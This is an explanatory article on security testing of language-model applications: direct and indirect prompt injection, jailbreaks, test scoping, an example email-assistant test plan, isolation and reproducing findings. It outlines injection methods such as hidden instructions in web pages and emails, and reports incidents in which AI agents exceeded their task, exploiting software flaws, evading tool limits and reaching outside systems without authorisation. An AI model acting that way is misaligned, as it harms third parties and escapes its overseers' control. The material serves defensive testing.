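# Adversarial prompt testing of language-model applications as a security assessment method

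## What is tested and why ordinary software tests fall short

Adversarial prompt testing assesses the security of software built on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Testers send the software hostile messages, or plant hostile text in the emails, web pages and files it reads. They record whether it leaks data, takes a harmful action or breaks its developer's rules. They test the whole LLM application, which includes the model and the prompts, data sources, tools and permissions around it. LLM applications include customer-support chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and browsers that act for their users.

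Hostile text of this kind already appears on the web. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies earlier work on these attacks, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 planted instructions. That is about one per 100,000 addresses, but a popular assistant reads so many pages in a day that it could still encounter them. The survey also cites a Google measurement in which malicious instructions on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

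### How an application assembles its context

A model writes each response from its context, a single body of text that the application's code assembles. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The code starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to act as a financial assistant and be concise. The code then adds the conversation so far, in which the user asked for a company's net income and the model answered. When the user asks about operating cash flow, the application searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the context, along with the new question, before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

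An agent is an application in which the model also chooses and carries out actions. The US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) describes an agent as typically a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of the user's inbox. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to choose its next step. After a dozen rounds, most of the context may be text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

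Model vendors intend these sources to carry different weight. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several vendors' documents into a ranking, of which these are the parts most relevant to a tester:

| Text in the context | Usual writer | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's developer | High |
| User message | The user | Medium |
| Earlier replies | The model | Low or none, depending on the vendor |
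| Retrieved documents, web pages, tool results | Anyone | None |

Vendors want their models to follow the ranking, but no mechanism inside the model enforces it. The application joins the pieces end to end, and the model reads them as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p the task prompt, d the data and ‖ the joining of two strings. Since F receives one string, an instruction in d reaches the model in the same form as an instruction in p.

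Developers mark the boundaries between parts of the context with delimiters, role labels and written warnings. These help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they "do not create a hard security boundary". *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model still processes the assembled context as text, so well-crafted content can weaken or bypass the markers. When two instructions conflict, the model's training determines which one it follows. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares this to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate permissions on the outsider's behalf.

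Database software once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection. Programs used to build a database query by pasting a user's input into a command, so an attacker could type a "name" that ended the name and began a new command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. The software developer Simon Willison hoped that language models could separate instructions from input in the same way. But he soon added to *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) that one OpenAI model already took its instruction and its input in separate fields, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

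Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly since late 2025 that the problem is, in practice, something to contain rather than solve. A tester can therefore assume that the underlying weakness is present. Applications differ in how easily an attacker can exploit it and in what the attacker gains.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreak

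On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In the simplest, the prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence asked it to print a joke phrase instead of translating. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again when Goodside added a warning about this trick to the prompt. Willison described the experiments the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection".

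Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, an attack in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. Researchers distinguish two common aims: goal hijacking, which turns the application to a different task, and prompt leaking, which extracts its hidden instructions. Users soon did both to a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got it to post absurdities and recite its own instructions.

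In these cases the person typing was the attacker, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examines indirect prompt injection, in which someone else hides an attack in content the application reads. For example, a recipe page might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any assistant that summarizes the page to finish with a remark about penguins. A cook who asks for a summary would get the remark too, without having written the instruction or seen it on the page. Some US government documents call this kind of attack agent hijacking when the target is an agent.

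Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Instructions hidden from the user on an open web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also attacked code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose, and described other routes, including emails and text that a user copies from an attacker's site. The products have since changed, but the threat model, meaning who the attacker is and what they can reach, still applies. An indirect attacker only needs a way to put text where the application will read it, without an account on the application or any contact with its user.

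A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For instance, a model that declines to write insults about a user's neighbour might write them if the user asks for them as dialogue for a play.

Authors disagree about where injection ends and jailbreaking begins. Greshake and colleagues counted attacks that bypass content restrictions as prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy lists jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as separate parts of one class, "direct prompting attacks", which covers any attack by the system's main user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by the attacker's objective, with jailbreaks aimed at prohibited content, and adds that a jailbreaker is typically the user. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target but an injection by its mechanism,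 which is to override an application's or user's instructions. On their account, neither category contains the other. For example, getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks none of the model's safety rules, while coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.

The disagreement over definitions affects the numbers researchers report. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public data sets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but left out dedicated jailbreak collections because these didn't fit their definition. Greshake's broader usage would have included them. For a tester, the useful distinction is whether an attack broke a rule set by the model's developer or one set by the application's developer, because different people usually have to fix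 each.

### What the attacker wants, can reach and knows

Security testers describe an attack by the attacker's position as well as by its type, and NIST supplies the most widely shared vocabulary for this. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. Like the previous edition, it arranges attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's announcement (2026) focuses on attacks against agents, which now have their own index. The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the March 2025 edition used "AI".

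The 2025 edition gives the terms in detail. It divides goals into four:

- an availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system;
- an integrity violation makes the system work towards the attacker's ends;
- a privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as a document in the context;
- misuse enablement removes restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use.

Jailbreaks mostly serve the last of these goals. Injections can serve any of the four.

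Capabilities describe what the attacker controls. An attacker with query access can send messages to the application, which is enough for direct injection. An attacker with resource control can change documents or web pages that the application will read, which indirect injection requires. The taxonomy also covers control of training data and of the model itself, which allow attacks that lie mostly outside prompt testing. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters, to black-box, where the attacker knows next to nothing. Damianakis and Psounis assume a black-box attacker who can tell whether the application is a chatbot or an agent but has not seen the system prompt's wording.

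Agents can also do damage without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Prompt tests are designed to find harm that an adversary causes on purpose, so a clean result is little evidence that an agent won't exceed its instructions without an attacker's prompting.

### Why a pass/fail test case fits badly

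An ordinary software test runs the software on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by a penetration testing manager at the security firm NVISO, contrasts two cases. A function that calculates a discount on 100 should return 10 every time, and any other answer is a bug. A request to summarize meeting notes may produce three bullet points on one run and two paragraphs on the next, and both can be right. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs.

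Failures vary in the same way. A chatbot that leaks its system prompt may quote, paraphrase or translate it, and a check for the exact wording catches only the quotation. A person or program has to judge whether a response is a leak.

Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's problem in a form that shows how far it lies from a normal test case. Let x be the attack text, R the model's response to a context containing x, and O the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for

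sup over x of Pr[judge(R, O) = true],

the highest probability, across all possible attack texts, that a judge would find the objective met. A conventional test case takes one x, runs it once and records a yes or a no. A single run is poor evidence about a probability. A single x is worse evidence about a maximum over every text an attacker could write.

Testers cannot try every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 50, or 10^250, sequences that are 50 tokens long. Developers also cannot rule out dangerous prompts by their form, as they might reject a letter typed into a number field, because a hostile prompt can be grammatical English. Damianakis and Psounis argue that working attacks follow a modest number of recurring strategies, which would let testers sample by strategy instead of by wording, though they present the completeness of their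 six classes as a hypothesis open to refutation.

NVISO describes a team that shipped a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against a set of known jailbreak patterns, and coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that wasn't in the set. The article doesn't name the team or the product, and the story illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

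Conventional tests still work for the code around the model. NVISO notes that authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits still behave predictably, and testers can check them in the usual way. They can check permissions too. If the mail tool refuses every address outside the company, a pass/fail test can confirm the refusal whatever the model writes. The more an application relies on such code for safety, the less it depends on how the model responds to a hostile prompt.

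### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and benchmarks

Organisations can test how an application withstands attack through several kinds of exercise, whose results are not interchangeable. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a particular system, within limits that the owner and testers agree in advance. It produces a list of weaknesses for the owner to repair, with the conditions under which each appears and the harm it allows. A red-team exercise starts with an adversary and a goal, such as reading an executive's mail, which the team pursues by any route the rules permit. The resulting report describes how far the team got, and often whether the defenders noticed. A benchmark runs a fixed set of tasks and attacks in the same way against many systems and produces scores for comparing them.

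Writers on AI use "red teaming" more loosely than this. NVISO uses it to mean adversarial security testing in general, and its story applies the term to a stored list of known attacks, which works more like a small private benchmark. Vassilev and colleagues describe both red teaming by human experts and an automated version in which one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a judge scores the results. A claim that a product "passed red teaming" therefore means little until the developer explains who attacked it, how, and for how long.

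Benchmarks make comparison easy but limit coverage. Damianakis and Psounis sorted public attack data by how each attack worked and found that widely used agent benchmarks tested only part of the range, and that entrants in a public competition favoured methods the benchmarks underrepresented. Human testers can follow up on whatever the target does, but their time is limited. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations of every kind may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit. They also caution that a result applies only to the time of the test, since new attacks appear and models change.

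In any of these exercises, the tester has to establish what could go wrong, how reliably an attacker could cause it and what harm would follow. For an email assistant, that means finding out whether a stranger's message can make it forward a private thread, how often the same message succeeds in a hundred attempts, and what the thread's owner could lose. The most reliable attack may not be the most harmful. A translation tool that prints a joke phrase on nine attempts out of ten is a nuisance, whereas an assistant that forwards private mail once in a hundred attempts may be a serious risk, since a stranger can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

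## How prompt testing is scoped within a security assessment

Before testing begins, the application's owner and the testers agree on a scope: which parts of the application to test, which attackers to imitate, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a success. They also write rules of engagement, which limit what testers may do, to which systems, when and with whose data. Much of the published advice on these choices comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that offers free security guidance.

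### The published guidance

The *AI Testing Guide*, which OWASP released in November 2025, lists 32 tests in four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. The application layer includes direct and indirect prompt injection, but also bias, hallucination and users' over-reliance on AI, so a security assessment team has to choose which tests to run. The team also has to work across layers. If a hostile email gets an assistant to send out a private file through a plugin, the injection falls under the application layer, the plugin's excessive access under infrastructure, and the file leak under data.

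OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, instead divides the work into eight consecutive phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP (2025) had announced an earlier red-teaming guide in January 2025. NeuralTrust (2026), a security firm that contributed to the manual, described the phases as they stood in the July draft. In the planning phase, the team sets objectives, assembles the right skills and agrees the rules of engagement. The persistence phase covers whether a compromise can outlast one chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. In the remediation phase, the team turns each successful attack into a test that developers rerun after later changes and a detection rule for the defenders.

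*AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's online AI Exchange, gives the most detail on how to run and judge a single test. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) focuses more on who makes each decision and whom the testers must warn. Five of its 15 steps come before anyone writes a risk scenario. The institute revised the guide after trying the method on an application that used retrieval-augmented generation.

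The main advice in both the Exchange chapter and the Japanese guide is to study the application before attacking it, test it as a whole, repeat attempts and combine prompt attacks with ordinary security testing. This overlap is good evidence of what professionals consider sound practice, but it does not prove that the methods work. Proof would require something like a comparison of how many planted weaknesses two teams find in the same application when only one team follows the guidance. The documents are also not fully independent. Three of the four come from one foundation, and the Japanese guide recommends an OWASP list of common vulnerabilities as a source of scenarios.

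### An email assistant as an example

Suppose a building-supplies company gives its 300 employees an email assistant. The assistant reads an employee's inbox, searches the company's shared documents and sends mail from the employee's address. The company wrote the application but rents the model from a commercial provider, whose API (an interface for requests between programs) returns the model's responses. The company hires two testers for two weeks.

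### The model alone or the whole application

The company could ask for a test of the model alone, in which testers send hostile prompts straight to the provider's API. That would be quick, but it would not show whether the application can be made to leak or send email, because the model alone has no access to an inbox and cannot send mail. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a secure, well-tested external model does not make the application around it secure, and advises testing the whole application. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a list of scoping questions from the security assessment firm Schellman, says the provider is responsible for its own network and API endpoints. The customer still has to protect its API keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor use.

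OWASP's Exchange chapter recommends sending attacks through the application's own interface, so they go through the same filters as a real attacker's messages. The model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings should match those in production. A different model version might respond differently to the same email, and a test copy without the mail tool couldn't show whether an attack would make the application send anything.

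Testing the model alone is still useful early on. The Japanese guide has testers try a broad range of known attacks on individual prompts, adapt the ones that work to the application, and then run those against the whole system. It also breaks an attack into three questions: whether the hostile text can get past any input checks and reach the model, whether it can make the model produce the harmful output, and whether that output can get past the remaining checks and do damage. For the email assistant, testers would check whether the email gets past the spam filter, whether the model writes a request to forward the file, and whether the mail tool carries it out. By recording all three answers, the company can see which defence stopped a failed attack. If only the spam filter stopped it, the assistant may still be vulnerable to the same text in a shared document.

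### Entry points, data and tools

An entry point is any place where an attacker can put text that will end up in the model's context. OWASP lists user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents, and recommends testing for injection at each one. The email assistant has at least three entry points: the chat box, incoming mail with its attachments, and the shared documents. Testing only the chat box would miss attacks from outside the company.

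In applications with document search, testers who paste a hostile document into the prompt skip the software that splits, indexes and ranks documents. If they upload it instead and nothing happens, the model may have resisted the attack, or the search may never have returned the document. The Exchange chapter therefore has testers add the document through the real upload route and confirm that a search finds it before they test whether the model acts on it. They should also plant hostile text in documents that rank low for a likely question, since ranking software sometimes returns unexpected passages.

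Next, the testers list what the application can read and do. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for the permissions of every plugin and library, because excessive permissions increase the damage an attacker can cause. The combination of permissions can matter more than any one of them. An assistant that only reads mail might summarize a hostile message wrongly, but it couldn't send a file to the attacker. The example assistant reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, a combination security writers call the "lethal trifecta". The testers' main attack goal is therefore to get the assistant to send private information outside the company in response to a stranger's email.

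### User roles and the tester's knowledge

Whether a request is an attack can depend on who sends it. For example, a finance director may be allowed to ask the assistant for a salary list that a warehouse worker is not allowed to see. The company should therefore give the testers accounts with different permissions, and they should check whether the account with fewer permissions can obtain data reserved for the other. OWASP adds a stricter test, in which testers query the search index directly with each account's credentials. If the index returns the salary list to the warehouse worker's account, the application fails the test even if the model's answer omits it, because the index has already released data that the account is not permitted to see.

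The scope also defines attackers by role. An outsider can only send mail, a supplier with editing rights to a shared folder can change documents, and an employee can change documents and use the chat box. The Japanese guide adds attackers who have broken through the firewall or work in the data centre. For some of these attackers, it allows a paper exercise instead of a live attack, depending on risk and difficulty.

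The company then decides how much to tell the testers, from nothing (black-box) to the full design (white-box). The choice can differ by component. The provider won't disclose its model's internal parameters, so the model stays a black box, but the company can share its own code and system prompt. With only two weeks, sharing these is usually better. Otherwise, the company might pay testers to spend the first week learning what a patient attacker could discover over several months, instead of testing. A short black-box exercise at the start can still show how much an outsider learns unaided.

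### The attempt budget

Because outputs vary, the plan has to state how many times the testers will run each attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises setting this number together with the criteria for success. Suppose the two testers choose six attack goals, write 20 versions of an attack for each, and run every version ten times. At 90 seconds each, the 1,200 attempts take 30 hours of computer time, which fits easily into two weeks.

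Conversations use up testing time much faster than single messages. OWASP advises running single-message and multi-message attacks separately, because a rule that holds in the first turn may fail by the tenth. If every attempt were a ten-turn conversation and each turn took as long as a single message, the 1,200 attempts would take 300 hours, nearly the whole fortnight. The testers would have to run several conversations at once or drop some versions.

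The provider may also limit the amount of testing. If its licence caps the number of queries, the Japanese guide tells testers to avoid flooding the service or sending single queries designed to exhaust its resources. Real attackers are not bound by these limits. For evasion attacks, in which altered inputs mislead a model, the Exchange chapter suggests searching until the effort exceeds what the relevant attacker would be able and willing to make. Under that rule, testers of the email assistant would need to persist far longer when simulating a criminal group after payment details than when simulating a bored employee. Few companies will pay for as much effort as a determined criminal might make, so the final report should state the number of attempts and the time taken.

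### What counts as success

The team defines success for each attack goal in advance and pairs each attack with a way of detecting it, because testers might otherwise see a strange reply and call it a success after the fact. The Exchange chapter gives the example of a support ticket with hidden text that asks for a database password. The matching check looks for a password lookup followed by any action that sends data outside. OWASP notes that, for effects like these, checking later actions usually works better than scanning the model's words. An assistant might say it has forwarded a file when it hasn't, or forward one without mentioning it.

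Crude checks produce false alarms. Another example in the chapter requests a colleague's phone number and searches the response for any series of digits, which would also flag a date or an invoice number. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated tools report many attacks as successful when they are not, and asks experts to verify the reported successes by hand.

The company must also choose how far the testers should go. The Japanese guide describes several levels of confirmation: pointing out that an attack might work, gathering evidence that it probably would, or carrying it out. For the email assistant, a draft addressed to the attacker would be evidence, and a message arriving in the attacker's mailbox would confirm that the attack works. Schellman encourages testers to show the full impact of a weakness within the agreed scope, because the owner can easily dismiss a vague possibility.

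Not every successful attack is serious enough to require a repair. In the Exchange chapter, a test fails if the severity of the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers know the published attacks, so likelihood is high wherever an attacker can type directly into the application. For indirect attacks, likelihood depends on whether someone can get text into the data unnoticed. The chapter also lets the owner take an alert into account if the response would come quickly enough to limit the harm. An alert might be enough when an assistant drafts a bad reply for later review, but it wouldn't help much once the salary list has reached a stranger's inbox. OWASP also cautions against dismissing severe outcomes solely because testers seldom observe them.

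The test plan should also include harmless requests, because an assistant that refuses to open any attachment would resist many attacks but fail users who need it to read attachments.

### What conventional testing covers

Schellman reminds its clients that the usual weaknesses of web applications remain when a company adds an AI feature. In the example, conventional testing of the code around the model covers three areas:

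- Access control: testers check whether each account can open only the documents its owner may see, and whether a document that the company deletes or restricts also disappears from the search index.
- Interfaces: they send requests directly to the mail tool, the search service and the software that reads attachments, including malformed requests and requests without permission.
- Output handling: they check what happens when a response contains links, web code or commands, since a browser or another program may act on them.

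The direct requests to the mail tool show whether a limit is enforced. If only a sentence in the system prompt stops the assistant from writing to outside addresses, the tool will accept a direct request to write to one. OWASP warns that nothing enforces such a control against injection. The chapter also advises confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. Otherwise the testers can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control had never worked.

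The plan for the email assistant might then look like this:

| Entry point | Attacker | Worst outcome | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | The assistant sends private files to a stranger | Send hostile mail from an outside test account and watch the mail server for planted text |
| Shared document | A supplier with editing rights | The assistant gives staff false payment details | Upload an altered document by the usual route, then ask realistic questions |
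| Chat box | An employee with few permissions | The assistant reveals the salary list | Ask for a planted file from the lower account, then query the index directly |
| Mail tool's interface | Someone with a stolen employee login | Mail leaves the company without approval | Send requests straight to the tool, without the model |

The final report should list any rows the team lacked time to test, because a reader could otherwise mistake an untested entry point for a safe one. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings, and the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the report to include high-risk scenarios that the team decided not to run for ethical, legal or social reasons.

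### Why the repair may lie outside the model

Suppose a hostile email gets the assistant to forward a planted file to an outside address in four of 100 attempts. The weakness appeared in the model's behaviour, but the company can't retrain a model it rents. Rewording the system prompt might lower the rate to one in 100, but this would mostly delay the leak, because an attacker can send more emails.

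The company controls the mail tool and could make it reject every outside address. If employees need the assistant to write to customers, the tool could instead hold each outside message until the employee approves the recipient and attachments. The finding should therefore describe the missing limit along with the hostile email, because a developer who is shown only the email may just block its wording.

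These repairs have limits. A ban on outside addresses makes the assistant less useful, and an attacker might still get it to send a false payment request to the finance department. Approval works only if people read what they approve. The Exchange chapter lists urgent wording, confusion and approval fatigue as ways around a human check, and recommends testing for them. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers filters on the model's input and output useful but not reliable enough to guarantee protection, and advises combining several measures. After a repair, the testers repeat the original attack and try to reach the same outcome by another route.

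### Authorisation, test accounts and planted data

The company can authorise attacks on its own application, but not on other organisations' systems. The model provider, the email host and any outside document service each have their own terms. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells testers to comply with those terms, request the logs they need from the providers and notify organisations that the attacks could affect. Some vendors give standing permission for certain tests through bug bounty programmes. For the email assistant, a written authorisation would name the testers, the dates, the systems, the permitted kinds of attack and the person who can stop the work. It would also state whether testers may send hostile mail to real employees. In this example they may not, because they can get the same answers using test accounts.

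The company creates temporary accounts for an invented director, an invented warehouse worker and an outside supplier. It fills their mailboxes and folders with plausible dummy data, such as a salary list of people who don't exist, so that a leak doesn't expose any real employee's salary. Each file contains a unique string. If that string turns up in an outgoing message, the testers know which file leaked and by what route. The testers own the outside addresses that receive the leaks. When the work ends, the company suspends or deletes the accounts and restores any settings it changed.

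The guidance conflicts somewhat on how to treat existing defences during a test. The Japanese guide suggests asking the company to suppress some alerts or exclude the test from monitoring, because attacks can flood the security staff with warnings. OWASP wants filters and detection to operate as they do in production, because an attacker would face them. A company can satisfy both by leaving the defences on and labelling the alerts that come from test accounts. If the company switches off a filter to see how the model behaves without it, the report should list those results separately.

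Testers record each attempt, including the settings used, so that they can repeat the attack after a fix. These records and the final report amount to instructions for attacking the company, so it must restrict who can read them.

### Isolation and stop conditions

Dummy data protects real secrets, but an agent under test can still affect the outside world. Testing can take place in production, which is the live system, in staging, which is a close copy made for testing, or in development, where programmers build the software. Production gives the most realistic results, but the test may slow the service for real users or damage their data. Staging avoids most of these risks, though the Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that its results may differ from those in production.

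Agents need stronger isolation than a chatbot that only returns text, because they may act beyond their task even when no one is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes such cases involving the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

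According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary of the report on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, the cases described in detail arose during ordinary tasks such as web searches and form-filling. Anthropic thought that stating the target, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of them. But vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training and on software that screens the model's actions. Testers can similarly give clear instructions to reduce the risk of stray actions and block network connections to limit what those actions can reach.

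The block on internet access must actually be in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which included the fourth case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Checking the connection beforehand would have taken far less work than these searches.

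In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The model was trying to break into a simulated network with its usual cyber safeguards off, so the 21% rate does not estimate how often an email assistant would act outside its intended scope. However, it shows that serious side effects can be common enough to appear in a short series of tests.

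In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind, in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Several of the preparations suit a prompt test of any agent:

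- Give the agent only the access it needs, and tell it the scope of its task and its rules of engagement.
- Where possible, use machines that the team discards after one use, and restrict the network to a short list of approved addresses through a monitored gateway.
- Build a way to block or end the agent's activity quickly, and rehearse using it.
- Attack the controls themselves before relying on them, and let AI systems do this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

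For the email assistant, the company would set up a staging copy whose mail server accepts every message and delivers none. The machine could reach only that server and the model provider. Before the first attack, the testers would try to open an outside website from the machine and send a message to an outside mailbox, to confirm that both attempts fail. Software can also monitor the test as it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

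The stop conditions define when the testers must halt without waiting for a meeting. In this example, they would stop if a message left the test server, if a real employee's data appeared in a response, or if the assistant tried to reach an address outside the approved list. The third case might cause no harm, because the network would refuse the connection. NIST, NSA and CISA would call it a near miss if a control incident had been reasonably foreseeable, and they want organisations to define criteria for near misses in advance. The testers would also need to check whether the assistant was following an attacker's instructions in a planted email, which is the behaviour the test was looking for, or acting on its own.

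The Japan AI Safety Institute asks the team to agree beforehand whom to call and how to repair any damage. It also asks them to prepare for a real attack during the test, because staff might otherwise dismiss it as part of the exercise. If the testers find an urgent and critical weakness, they tell the people responsible at once, without waiting for the report.

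## How a finding is reproduced when outputs vary

When testers report a successful attack, the application's developers usually try it themselves. If the attack succeeds on one attempt in ten, their first try will probably fail, and they may dismiss the report as a false alarm. To prevent this, testers keep as many conditions as possible the same between attempts and measure how often the attack succeeds.

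### Random sampling

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

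P(i, T) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model's next token will either begin a refusal or begin to comply with an attack, and the refusal token scores two points higher. The model complies 2% of the time at temperature 0.5, 12% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the model refuses. One token can determine the rest of the response because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

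Testers could set the temperature to zero to get steadier results, but would then be testing a different configuration from the one an attacker faces. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) accept such tests as a control but advise against relying on them alone when the product samples at random.

### Arithmetic that depends on server load

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

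In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that changing server load is the main reason a language model's outputs vary at temperature zero. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. A tester who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers if the load changes in between. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's parallel calculations finish. According to the lab, servers using other kinds of processor have the same problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the lab's own test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. After the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 runs matched.

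Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much these effects change token probabilities. They ran prompts 50 times in batches of two to 16, on four small open models and four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. Larger batches increased the variation. The pattern follows from the formula above, in which a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1−p)δ. A change of 0.1 in the score therefore moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.1 points. Server load thus matters most when an attack leaves token probabilities near 50%. Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single processor, and expect that splitting a model across several would add more variation.

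Variation in outputs can change the verdict on an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a test in which jailbreak prompts were run 49 times each with a setting that should always pick the top-scoring token. Each prompt should have succeeded every time or never, but some succeeded only part of the time. The paper names splitting the model across several processors as the suspected cause.

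Developers who run their own models can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so outputs can be repeated even at temperatures above zero. However, rerunning a test with the same seed repeats the same draw, so it adds no evidence about how often the attack succeeds.

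### Silent changes to the model

A tester who reruns an attack a month later may be testing a different system under the same name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. In either case, the tester cannot tell from the old result alone that it no longer applies.

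In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 large, lasting shifts, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change between a test and a retest three months later. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes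 regularly. The method doesn't show whether a shift came from a new model or from new hardware or software.

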